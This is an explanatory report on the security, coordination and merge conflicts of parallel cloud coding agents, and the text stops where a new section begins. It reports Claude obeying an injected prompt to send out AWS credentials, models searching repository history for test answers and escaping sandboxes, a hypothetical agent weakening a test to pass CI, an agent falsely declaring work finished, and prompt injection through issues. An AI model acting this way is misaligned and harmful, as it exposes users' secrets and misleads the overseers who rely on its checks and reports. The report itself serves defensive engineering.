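# Running many coding agents in parallel in the cloud: security, review and containment

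## What is a fleet of cloud coding agents made of?

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that works in a loop with tools to read and edit code, run commands and react to the results. A fleet is many coding agents that one person or organisation runs at the same time. A laptop can run a handful, but larger fleets run on machines rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A developer can then hand out a dozen tasks and come back later to a dozen finished sets of proposed code changes, but in the meantime the agents work unsupervised with access to the company's code. Much of the engineering around a fleet is meant to limit what can go wrong during that time.

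### One task, from request to merged code

The payments company Stripe runs a fleet of agents called minions. *Minions*, a two-part article from early 2026 by Stripe engineer Alistair Gray, follows a task through the whole system. A task usually begins when an engineer tags the minion app in a Slack thread, and the thread and its links become the agent's instructions.

The request goes to an orchestrator, the software that starts agents, gives them tasks, collects their results and stops them. Each minion gets its own "devbox", the same type of AWS virtual machine that Stripe's human engineers use. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, though many of them share one physical server. Stripe keeps a pool of devboxes running with the code already copied onto them, so one is ready within ten seconds. The devbox also serves as a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which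 files, processes and network addresses an agent can reach. A minion inside it cannot reach customer data, the live payment systems or arbitrary internet addresses.

The program Git keeps the code in a repository, a collection of files with their full history. The agent works on a clone, its own copy of the repository, and on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version. It records its edits as commits, then pushes (uploads) the branch to a shared server. Merging adds the branch's changes to the main version. Git can usually merge two branches by itself if they have changed different parts of a file. If they have changed the same lines in different ways, which is called a textual conflict, Git stops and someone else has to decide what those lines should say.

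The second part of Stripe's *Minions* describes a "blueprint", a program that lays out the steps of a minion's run. The language model handles steps such as implementing the task, while ordinary code handles steps that should work the same way every time, such as pushing the branch or running linters (programs that check code for style and common mistakes). Stripe found that using ordinary code for these steps saves money and gives the agent fewer chances to make mistakes.

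A push sets off continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. Stripe runs the relevant tests from a set of more than three million. If a failing test has a known automatic fix, the system applies it. Otherwise, the failure goes back to the agent, which gets one more attempt. After the second CI run, the branch returns to the engineer whether or not it passes, because Stripe judged that further rounds weren't worth running.

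The engineer receives a pull request, a set of proposed code changes to be checked before they are merged. If it looks right, the engineer asks a colleague to review it. Other teams have dropped human review. The programmer Simon Willison has described a group at StrongDM that builds software with agents and has no human look at the code.

The order of the steps can also differ. By default, GitHub doesn't run CI on code from its hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, until someone with write access has looked at the code and approved the run. GitHub does this because CI jobs can hold secrets, and an agent's change might alter the files that define those jobs. The agent can still run tests inside its own sandbox while it waits.

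Once an agent finishes its work, its machine can be discarded or saved. GitHub's platform discards it. Every session, meaning one execution of the agent, gets a fresh sandbox, and a later request on the same task starts another (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, *AgentLogs*, 2026). Cognition, which sells an agent called Devin, saves the machine because an agent that has opened a pull request may wait hours or days for a review. *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (Cognition, 2026) describes saving the machine's memory, running processes and files, switching it off, and restoring everything when an answer arrives. This preserves the agent's working state, along with anything harmful that got into it.

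### What changes when the agent leaves the laptop

An agent on a developer's own computer can often reach whatever the developer can. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among routine-looking setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. A cloud machine that starts from a clean template has no personal credentials file and no browser with the developer's email open.

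Running agents in the cloud also removes the limit that a single machine puts on how many can run at once. Anthropic (2026), summarizing a talk by an engineer at Cursor, which makes a code editor and agents, reports that local agents compete for one machine's resources and stall at one or two tasks at a time. That limit is probably too low, since Willison has had six running at once and quotes another developer who runs between three and eight.

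In exchange, the organisation takes on three new risks. One is that stored secrets may be exposed. Agents and CI jobs need passwords and access tokens to fetch code and call other services. InfoQ (2026) notes that on shared machines that run automated jobs, an agent can read environment variables and configuration files, which often contain such secrets.

Agents can also run unattended. GitHub's command-line agent asks permission before it acts, but Stripe lets its minions act without asking, reasoning that a mistake can damage only one devbox. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Removing permission prompts may reduce safety less than it seems to, since Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the prompts they were shown.

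The last is a shared control system. A commercial orchestrator may manage thousands of machines, and in Cognition's account each session inherits the permissions of the engineer who started it. An intruder in the orchestrator could therefore act as any of those engineers. An ordinary failure in a shared system also affects every session that depends on it. Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026) describes an outage on 17 August 2026, when several GitHub services went down for seven hours and 47 minutes after traffic hit a new peak. GitHub did not blame agents for the outage, but a fleet that depends on such a service for pushes and CI has to wait until it returns.

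### Who secures which layer

How much of this the customer has to build depends on what it rents. Stripe rents plain virtual machines and builds the rest, while a company that turns on GitHub's agent gets most of the system ready-made.

| Layer | Plain machines (Stripe on AWS) | Hosted agent (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, and the software that separates virtual machines | AWS | GitHub and its suppliers |
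| Orchestrator | Stripe | GitHub |
| Sandbox and network rules | Stripe | GitHub supplies a firewall; the customer can change it or turn it off |
| Who may start an agent | Stripe | GitHub requires write access; the customer sets further policy |
| Secrets and tools within the agent's reach | Stripe | Mostly the customer |
| Approval of changes | Stripe | GitHub requires a human to merge; the customer decides who, and how carefully |

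GitHub's built-in limits are fairly strict. The agent can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The person who requested the work cannot approve it either. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says the agent can access only the repository where it is working. Several other protections are only defaults, and customers can disable the security scans on the agent's code or let CI run without approval. GitHub advises enterprises to decide on such policies before they give anyone access to the agent. Provider settings cannot verify that a change does what the business needs.

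Anthropic's experience gives some idea of where the weak points lie. Across its products the standard isolation software held up, while a proxy that Anthropic had written itself to filter outgoing traffic let data escape. These were products in which a user typically works with one agent, so the evidence is indirect for fleets. Still, it suggests that a company building its own fleet should worry most about the parts it wrote last. (How the isolation works, and how well the different kinds compare, is a subject of its own.)

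### How many agents are at work

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. The figures come from GitHub's annual Octoverse report via EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which gives the September number as 110 million. The report's totals generally cover both private and public repositories. Xataka points out that the 40% includes only drafts that GitHub could detect as an agent's. The figure also does not separate cloud agents from agents on laptops.

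Outside counts, which cover only public repositories, are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker of agent activity, found an agent's mark on 32.5% of the pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September. Amplifying (2026) found one on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests in data to 1 December. A sample of the most recent pull requests covers only a short period, so the drop does not necessarily mean that use fell. Both figures are minimums because much agent work carries no mark.

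The best public measurement of cloud agents is Richards and colleagues' dataset. They checked about 1.86 million public repositories with at least ten stars (a star is a user's bookmark) and found that 40,565 of them, or 2.18%, had used GitHub's cloud agent platform. Those repositories logged 635,886 sessions between May 2025 and September 2026, an average of roughly one per repository per month. Daily sessions peaked at about 3,000 in early April 2026 and had fallen to about 840 by September.

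That decline seems at odds with GitHub's statement, reported in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), that use of Copilot cloud agent grew 230% in a year. Both can be true if the growth happened in private repositories, or in new ones with few stars, but neither source shows whether it did.

Most projects are nowhere near running a fleet. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, which Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology analysed. The median repository saw one or two in three months. Repositories with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, because a few of them ran agents very hard. The data are old for this field, but the lopsided pattern fits what companies report about themselves:

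- Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week in early 2026 that minions had written entirely and humans had reviewed.
- At Cursor, agents working alone on cloud machines created 35% of the pull requests that the company merged internally, as of about the same time.
- Cursor also set hundreds of agents to work simultaneously on a single project, a web browser. Willison relates that they ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

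GitHub evidently expects more coding agents to run in parallel. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a redesign intended to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once.

### Where harm comes from

Anthropic groups the risks of agents by origin: user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attack. Its cases mostly involve one agent at a time, so applying them to a fleet requires some extrapolation.

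User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice, for instance telling an agent to get around a check that the user finds annoying. In a fleet, the same instruction can go to every agent. Willison's six agents in November 2025 all ran the same prompt, each on a different repository, with approvals and sandboxing switched off. He told them to delete the directory that holds a project's CI configuration and replace it with a new one. The prompt worked as he intended, but a mistake in it would have caused the same fault in all six repositories, and an orchestrator could as easily have sent it to six hundred.

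Model misbehaviour means harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test and escape a sandbox to finish a task. It reports that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. If one agent in a fleet weakens a test to get its change through CI, and that change is merged, the weakened test will also pass faulty work from every other agent.

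Outsiders can attack the orchestrator or the network as they would any other software. They can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input that makes it follow their instructions. The text might be in a web page, a bug report or a project's README file. GitHub describes a version that needs more than one agent. Its customers can set up automations that start an agent when a certain event occurs, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request). Text from a stranger could then enter the agent's prompt, and an issue that this agent opens could start a second automation. GitHub therefore ignores events from people without write access by default. It also removes hidden text from issues and comments before the agent receives them, but this doesn't stop instructions written in visible text.

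All of these risks exist with a single agent, but adding agents creates more conflicts to manage, more output to check and more chances for a rare error. The number of pairs of agents whose changes might clash grows fastest, from 45 with ten agents on one codebase to 499,500 with a thousand. Output grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, and at Stripe's rate reviewers already face about 260 minion pull requests every working day. The sessions that Richards and colleagues collected averaged 45.6 tool calls, more than a third of them shell commands. At that average, a developer running one session a day would take nearly three years to meet a mistake that happens once in 45,000 calls, while a fleet running a thousand sessions a day would meet it about daily.

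## How is work divided among many agents, and does adding agents help?

Each of Stripe's minions gets a separate task, so the engineer who writes the request has already divided the work. Dividing the work is harder when many agents build one large program together, because something has to split the program into tasks, stop two agents from doing the same one, and combine the results. Cursor tried several ways of doing this while its agents built the web browser FastRender. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, has described the designs that failed and the one that lasted.

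### A shared list of tasks

At first all of Lin's agents had the same role. A shared file recorded which agent was working on which task, and each agent read it, claimed a task and updated its entry. Two agents reading the file at the same moment could claim the same task, so Lin added a lock, a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. An agent had to take the lock, change the file and release the lock before another agent could write to it.

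This went badly, as Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. Agents kept the lock too long, crashed while holding it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. (A later article by Lin puts it at one to three.)

Lin then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency. An agent can read the file at any time and prepare its change, but the write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. The agent must then read the new version and try again. The method is called "optimistic" because it assumes these clashes are rare. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still picked small, safe changes, and none of them took on a hard problem from start to finish.

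### Planners and workers

Lin next gave agents different jobs. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Every round had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the next round. So Lin dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went. The added work overloaded the executor. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes it sleeping at random, writing code itself and declaring the project finished when it wasn't.

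The design that lasted works like this:

1. A root planner studies the user's instructions and the current code, and writes tasks. It writes no code.
2. If one area is too big for it, the planner starts a subplanner, which takes over that area and can start subplanners of its own.
3. A worker picks up one task and completes it in its own copy of the repository. It doesn't communicate with other workers.
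4. The worker pushes its changes and sends a report to the planner that wrote the task, including any problems it noticed.
5. The planner reads the report, fetches the latest code and writes more tasks.

For a while, an integrator agent also checked and merged all the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, the changes piled up, so Lin removed the integrator and let workers merge their own. He says most commits merged without conflict because the planners kept the tasks separate.

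The system made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin gave a higher figure, "thousands", and said about 2,000 agents ran at once, some 300 to a machine. The average over the week-long run was at most about 180 commits an hour, since the whole project had nearly 30,000 commits.

Part of this speed came from tolerating mistakes. When Lin required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stall the whole run, because workers left their tasks to fix it and many got in each other's way by trying the same fix at once. After he relaxed the rule, errors kept appearing, but other agents soon fixed them and the number of errors stayed roughly steady. Lin concluded that such a system needs a separate release branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it.

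The layout of the code also affected speed. Hundreds of agents compiling one large program at the same time overloaded the disks. A later run, with the browser split into many self-contained packages, spent far less time compiling and progressed several times faster.

### Did the browser work?

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build it and got 34 compile errors, as described in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The blogger also found that recent pull requests had been merged with failing CI, and could not find a clean build among the last 100 commits. This doesn't disprove Lin's account of errors that come and go, because 100 commits take six minutes at his peak rate. But Cursor had not marked any version as working, so outsiders had no way to check its screenshots.

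A few days later the repository had build instructions, and Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, got the browser running. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from a huge plus icon near the search button. JavaScript was off because one agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates FastRender's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm expects a change to this code to take about four times as long as a change to code that scores 4. It sells the tool that produced these scores, so it has an interest in finding problems, but it uses the same scale for its other clients.

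Cursor replies that FastRender was an experiment. Lin told Willison that nobody meant it for real use and that it was built to see how the agents behaved at scale. Software Improvement Group accepts this, and Lin later wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software". This is a fair answer to criticism of the browser's quality, but it doesn't settle whether the project needed so many agents.

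The critic had a go at that question. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote 20,000 lines of Rust that display web pages without any outside Rust libraries. FastRender had borrowed libraries for parts of its page layout and for JavaScript. The smaller browser had a human steering it and a narrower goal, so the two aren't a fair match. Still, the difference in cost must be enormous: Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens for FastRender, worth several million dollars at list prices. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.)

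Cursor has since rebuilt its system and tested it by having the agents rewrite SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust from the documentation alone. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that every version of the new system passed the whole test suite, while the old one got bogged down in merge conflicts. This shows that the design of a fleet matters a good deal, but not how well a single agent would have done.

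### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's best-known experiment of this kind had no planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent worked on its own clone of the repository in its own container, a kind of sandbox. When a session ended, a loop started a new one.

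An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks` and pushing the file to the shared Git branch. Git rejects a push if the branch has commits the agent hasn't fetched, so a second agent trying to claim the same task had to fetch first, saw the file and chose another task. When an agent finished, it merged in the other agents' changes, pushed its own and deleted its task file.

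Carlini calls these files locks, but agents claim them using optimistic concurrency. Each file also covers only one task, so an agent working on another task never has to wait for it. That is probably why the scheme worked when Cursor's single locked file did not.

Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, and wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust. It can compile Linux for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as SQLite, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It isn't a full replacement for GCC, the standard open-source compiler. It uses GCC for a small part of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of building a program, were still buggy. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

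For much of the project, the work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a different failing one. Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder to divide because it is one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

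Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the finished kernel failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow it down. Agents with different selections found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

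The compiler run had no single-agent comparison either. Carlini had used the same project to test earlier Claude models. The compiler built by Opus 4.5 could not compile any large real program, while the one built by Opus 4.6 could, so at least part of the success was due to the model.

### How much do extra agents improve the result?

Several studies from 2026 did make the comparison. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex on 60 randomly drawn tasks, each to build a whole program or library. Half came from NL2Repo, a benchmark that supplies only a written specification. The rest came from ProgramBench, which also gives the agent a runnable copy of the original program.

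In one setup, a single agent did everything. In the other, an extra sentence in the prompt allowed it to launch up to 20 subagents, each with its own conversation but working on the same files. A run ended when the agent declared the job done, or after four hours. Lyu and colleagues saved the code every five minutes and scored each copy on tests that the agents couldn't see.

| Tasks and model | Tests passed: one agent / with subagents | Minutes: one agent / with subagents | Cost: one agent / with subagents |
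|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% / 70.6% | 26.6 / 19.3 | $3.02 / $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% / 77.4% | 39.3 / 40.2 | $5.69 / $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% / 71.0% | 18.0 / 24.0 | $1.77 / $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% / 84.2% | 60.8 / 52.4 | $5.50 / $14.30 |

(The costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices throughout, so for the two newer models they reflect token use rather than the actual bill.)

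Using subagents raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. These gains are uncertain because two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and one program accounted for more than half of the 4.7-point gain. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. After spending $3 on an NL2Repo task, it was passing 67.1% of the tests, compared with 31.5% with subagents.

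Subagents can lower the success rate on small tasks. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 354 tasks on three products, each with subagents switched on and off. On SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to fix one issue in an existing codebase, Claude Code solved 83% of the tasks alone and 59% with subagents. Kimi Code fell from 77% to 59%, and Codex stayed at 71%. On LoopsBench, which had the longest tasks, Claude Code rose from 7.1% to 21.4% with subagents, but this was only four more tasks solved out of 28.

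In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line tool. It spent 17 minutes on shared code, then started 20 subagents and waited for them all to finish, assuming they had two hours. Time ran out before it could combine or test anything, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Some commands were missing, including one that a subagent never wrote.

Adding agents tends to help most when the model does badly alone. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) put a manager agent in charge of two or four "engineer" agents. On PaperBench, where the task is to write the code behind a research paper, the weakest model, MiniMax 2.5, rose from 10.5% with one agent to 36.1% with a team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 57.2% to 63.3%. The abstract reports only MiniMax's gains, which were 25.6 points on PaperBench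 and 14.7 on Commit0, a library-writing benchmark. The average gains across the three models tested were 13.0 and 8.1 points. The team cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as much as one agent. Letting a single agent take twice as many steps made little difference, so the team's gains did not come simply from working longer.

Teams of agents also don't usually finish sooner than a single agent. Geng and Neubig's teams took 1.2 to 2.5 times as long, partly because changes had to be tested and merged one at a time. Li and colleagues compared average times for 15 combinations of product and benchmark, and runs with subagents were slower in 14. The NL2Repo benchmark, in Lyu and colleagues' study, is an exception. Its tests check each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel can start passing early. After five minutes, the score was 47.2% with subagents and 16.9% without. ProgramBench's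 tests run the whole program, so nothing passes until the parts are connected.

### Where the gain comes from

Lyu and colleagues looked more closely at 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, where subagents had seemed to help more. With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents added 8.8 points on average. Single agents often stopped as soon as one of their own checks passed, even though much of the program was still wrong. So the researchers added one sentence to a single agent's prompt, telling it to try out every part of the original program and record the results before writing any code. That added 6.7 points on average and cost 50% more, whereas subagents cost 275% more. The median gains were only 1.3 points for the sentence and 4.9 for subagents, so a few tasks account for much of the average gains.

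With GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, the single agent already worked longer before stopping. Subagents added just 2.8 points, and the extra sentence didn't help. As models get better at checking their work, subagents add less.

Investigation is also where extra agents paid off best in a study from the AI company Cohere. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with a lead agent and a team of workers. The teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. To compare ways of using the workers, the researchers calculated how much each extra dollar bought:

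η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo)

Here R is the average score and C is the total cost. When the workers only explored the program and planned, and the lead wrote the code, η was 3.8 points per $100. The other ways of dividing the work gave at most 2.4. Switching the planners to a much cheaper model raised η to 51. When the cheap model wrote code instead, η was −12, meaning the team cost more than a single agent and did worse. The lead can ignore a poor report from a worker, but it has to repair or rewrite poor code.

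How far this applies depends on the task. On Commit0, the agents start from a skeleton of the finished library, so there is much less to plan, and workers were most useful for writing code. Samway and colleagues saw the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues saw them on hard ones. The two studies used different software to run their teams of agents, which may or may not explain the difference.

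Lyu and colleagues kept agents working for up to 20 hours on three hard tasks and found that a single agent tended to get stuck making small edits to the same code. Restarting it with an empty conversation helped it make faster progress again. A subagent always starts with an empty conversation, so restarting a single agent now and then provides some of the same advantage.

The other factor is how the code is organised. On one of the tasks, a tool for viewing differences between files, the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files and finished 16.2 points ahead. The team spent $1,201 and the single agent $260, but the team was also ahead at equal cost. On a second task, the two scored about the same. On the third, a compiler, the team finished 20.4 points behind. About a third of the tests it lost there had passed until its main agent added an error check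 that rejected valid programs. The main agent ran 27 checks afterwards, but all used one-line programs, which the faulty error check accepted.

### How many agents, and does anyone need to lead them?

In the studies with a leader, adding agents stopped helping quite early. Geng and Neubig's results on Commit0 improved when the number of engineers rose from two to four, but got worse with eight. In Samway and colleagues' teams, adding workers that wrote or checked code made no difference beyond four, while adding planners still helped at 16.

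A manager agent has to choose the right tasks as well as enough of them. In Geng and Neubig's system, the manager first maps which parts of the program depend on which, and lets work on a part start only when everything it depends on has been merged. Even so, two runs on the same library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of its tests. In the 34.3% run, the manager assigned an agent to the file that much of the rest relied on. It never did so in the 8.7% run, and that team passed fewer tests than a single agent, which passed 17.4%.

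Agents also need separate copies of the code. Geng and Neubig gave each engineer agent a worktree, a separate working copy of a Git repository that shares its history with other copies on the same machine. When the agents shared one folder, with instructions to stay out of each other's files, Claude Sonnet 4.5's PaperBench score dropped from 63.3% to 55.5%, below its score as a single agent. A third of the coordination failures that Li and colleagues catalogued involved shared files or merging.

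*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, has run 1,024 agents together without a leader. Each agent chooses its own task, announces it in a shared log, messages the others to resolve overlaps, and merges its changes through Git. On the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, with six hours for each task, increasing the number of agents from one to 128 raised the average score from 19.3% to 28.8%. On one of those tasks, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

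These comparisons hold time equal but don't account for cost, so they mostly matter to someone with a deadline and a large budget. On pandoc, the last step used eight times as many agents and raised the score by four points. The results still cast doubt on Lin's conclusion that agents without a hierarchy avoid hard problems. Zhan and colleagues used a newer model and gave the agents a better way to communicate than a single locked file, and nobody has tested which of the two made the difference.

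### Which tasks gain from more agents?

Most companies have a backlog of separate requests, as Stripe does, and can give each one to a different agent rather than split a single program among hundreds of agents. None of these studies measured using one agent per request, but it ought to scale well until the changes start to conflict or reviewers fall behind. For a small fix, the evidence favours one agent over a team.

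For a single large project, extra agents are most likely to help if the work splits into parts that can each pass or fail on their own, like the compiler's test suites and NL2Repo's modules. Agents can also help by exploring an unfamiliar program in parallel or trying rival solutions to the same problem. In one case from Li and colleagues, the lead agent combined its own version of a game environment with a subagent's, and the combined version passed 292 of 391 tests, while a single agent's version didn't build.

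A task that doesn't split well can sometimes be changed so that it does. Carlini used GCC to split up the kernel task, and Lin split the browser into packages. Someone has to notice that the agents are stuck, and the kernel task also required a reliable compiler to compare against. Most new software has no equivalent reference.

The code that connects the other parts of a program is the hardest to divide among agents. Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents rebuild Lua, a small programming language. The main agent wrote the core and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a different subagent. The team failed 76 tests that a single agent passed, and 69 of those depended on a piece of the core that two libraries needed and no agent on the team had written.

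## How often do agents' changes conflict, and what prevents it?

When several agents each write part of a program, the parts may not fit together, even if every agent did its own task well. Sometimes Git detects the problem and stops the merge, but sometimes the merge goes through and the program breaks afterwards.

### Two kinds of conflict

Suppose a file contains the line `timeout = 30`. One agent changes it to `timeout = 60` because slow requests are failing, and another changes it to `timeout = 10` because users are waiting too long. To merge the two agents' branches, Git finds their merge base, the latest commit that both branches contain, and compares each branch with it. If only one branch had changed the line, Git would use the changed version. Because both branches changed it differently, Git reports a textual conflict.

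A semantic conflict is harder to spot because the merge succeeds. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, describes an invoice program in which one agent renames the field `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents. Another agent, working in its own copy of the code, writes a function that adds up `amount`. The agents have edited different files, so Git merges both changes, but the new function reads a field that no longer exists. Depending on the programming language, the error appears either when the program is built or only when the function runs.

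Some semantic conflicts produce no error. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that reads prices from a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps recently read prices in memory, and changes the existing update function to clear the old price from it. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. After the merge, someone uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, but the service keeps returning the cached price of 100.

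With n agents on the same code, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could conflict, which is 190 pairs for twenty agents and 4,950 for a hundred. The number of failed merges can grow more slowly, because changes merge one at a time. When Muku simulated n agents rewriting the same file, there were n − 1 conflicts. But finding out in advance which changes are compatible requires considering every pair, and some problems may appear only when three changes are combined.

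### How often pull requests clash on GitHub

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), the largest count of these conflicts, reports textual conflicts in 29,609 of 107,026 recreated merges (27.67%). The sample was drawn from 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. It includes only pull requests that were still open or had closed without a merge, and whose merge with the target branch could be recreated. The median conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files.

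The rate for agent pull requests in general is probably well below that. Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because Git keeps no record of conflicts that someone resolved before the merge. The ones they kept make up only about 15% of the dataset, and pull requests that stay open longer have more chances to conflict. If none of the others had conflicted, the rate for the whole dataset would be about 4%. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between.

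OpenAI's Codex wrote 69% of the sample and had the highest conflict rate, 31.9%, while GitHub Copilot had the lowest, 15.2%. The agents worked on different repositories and tasks, so this doesn't show that Codex is worse at avoiding conflicts. Larger pull requests conflicted more often, with the rate rising from 9.9% for changes of about two lines to nearly 30% for changes of about 25 lines. Beyond that the rate levelled off at around a third, so splitting work into smaller pull requests may not help much unless they are very small.

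These conflicts could be with a human's work. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked instead at pairs of agent pull requests. Of the 33,596 agent pull requests in their dataset, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. They sampled 747 such pairs and could test 716 by merging one pull request with the other. Textual conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) when both pull requests came from the same product, such as two instances of Codex, and in 48 of 115 (41.7%) when they came from different products.

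The lower figure is the relevant one for most fleets, because 99.5% of the concurrent pairs in the dataset came from a single product. The higher figure may not mean much. A follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

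The 19.8% rate is not a reliable basis for predicting how many conflicts a fleet of 20 agents would have (38 among its 190 pairs). The sample took at most one pair of each kind from a repository, so the busy repositories that contain most of the pairs counted no more than quiet ones. In a larger set of 577,045 concurrent pairs, Subramanian and colleagues found that only 7.38% had edited any file in common.

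Across the 167 conflicting pairs, about 42% of Git's conflict reports involved a file that one or both branches had created or deleted, rather than two edits to an existing file. In 26.8% of the reports, one branch had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. These percentages count reports, not pairs, so a single pair with many conflicted files can be counted many times. The 167 pairs had 1,646 conflicted files in total.

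### Conflicts between pull requests that share no files

In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs (47.3%), the two pull requests hadn't edited any of the same files. This can happen when the branches start from different versions of the code. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits `parser.py`. On Wednesday someone merges a different change to `parser.py` into the main version. Agent B starts on Thursday from the updated code and edits only `report.py`. To merge A's and B's branches, Git compares each with the last version they share, called the merge base, which here is Monday's code. Compared with that, B's branch includes Wednesday's change to `parser.py`, which conflicts with A's.

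In this example, A's branch is out of date and would conflict with the main version even if B didn't exist. Subramanian and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the 79 pairs were like this, because they had no record of the main version at the time. They were able to rebuild both changes from a common starting point for 48 of the pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A good part of the measured conflict rate may therefore come from old branches rather than from conflicts between agents' changes. Updating a branch before comparing it with others should help distinguish the two causes.

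An orchestrator that only compares lists of edited files would miss nearly half of these conflicts. It can try the merge instead, which took a median of 0.02 seconds in Subramanian and colleagues' logs. At that speed, testing all 4,950 pairs of a hundred agents would take less than two minutes.

### Do humans have fewer conflicts?

Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study of 2,731 open-source Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. That study counted merges that developers had carried out, so its result is hard to compare with the 19.8% for pairs of agent pull requests. Xu and colleagues got that figure by merging pull requests that were open at the same time with each other, including pairs the project might never have merged. The 27.67% figure is also hard to compare because it excludes every pull request that was merged.

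There is no good evidence yet on whether agents' changes conflict more or less often than humans' do. A fair comparison would test human and agent pull requests from the same repositories in the same way, which Ogenrwot and Businge plan to do.

### Clean merges that break the program

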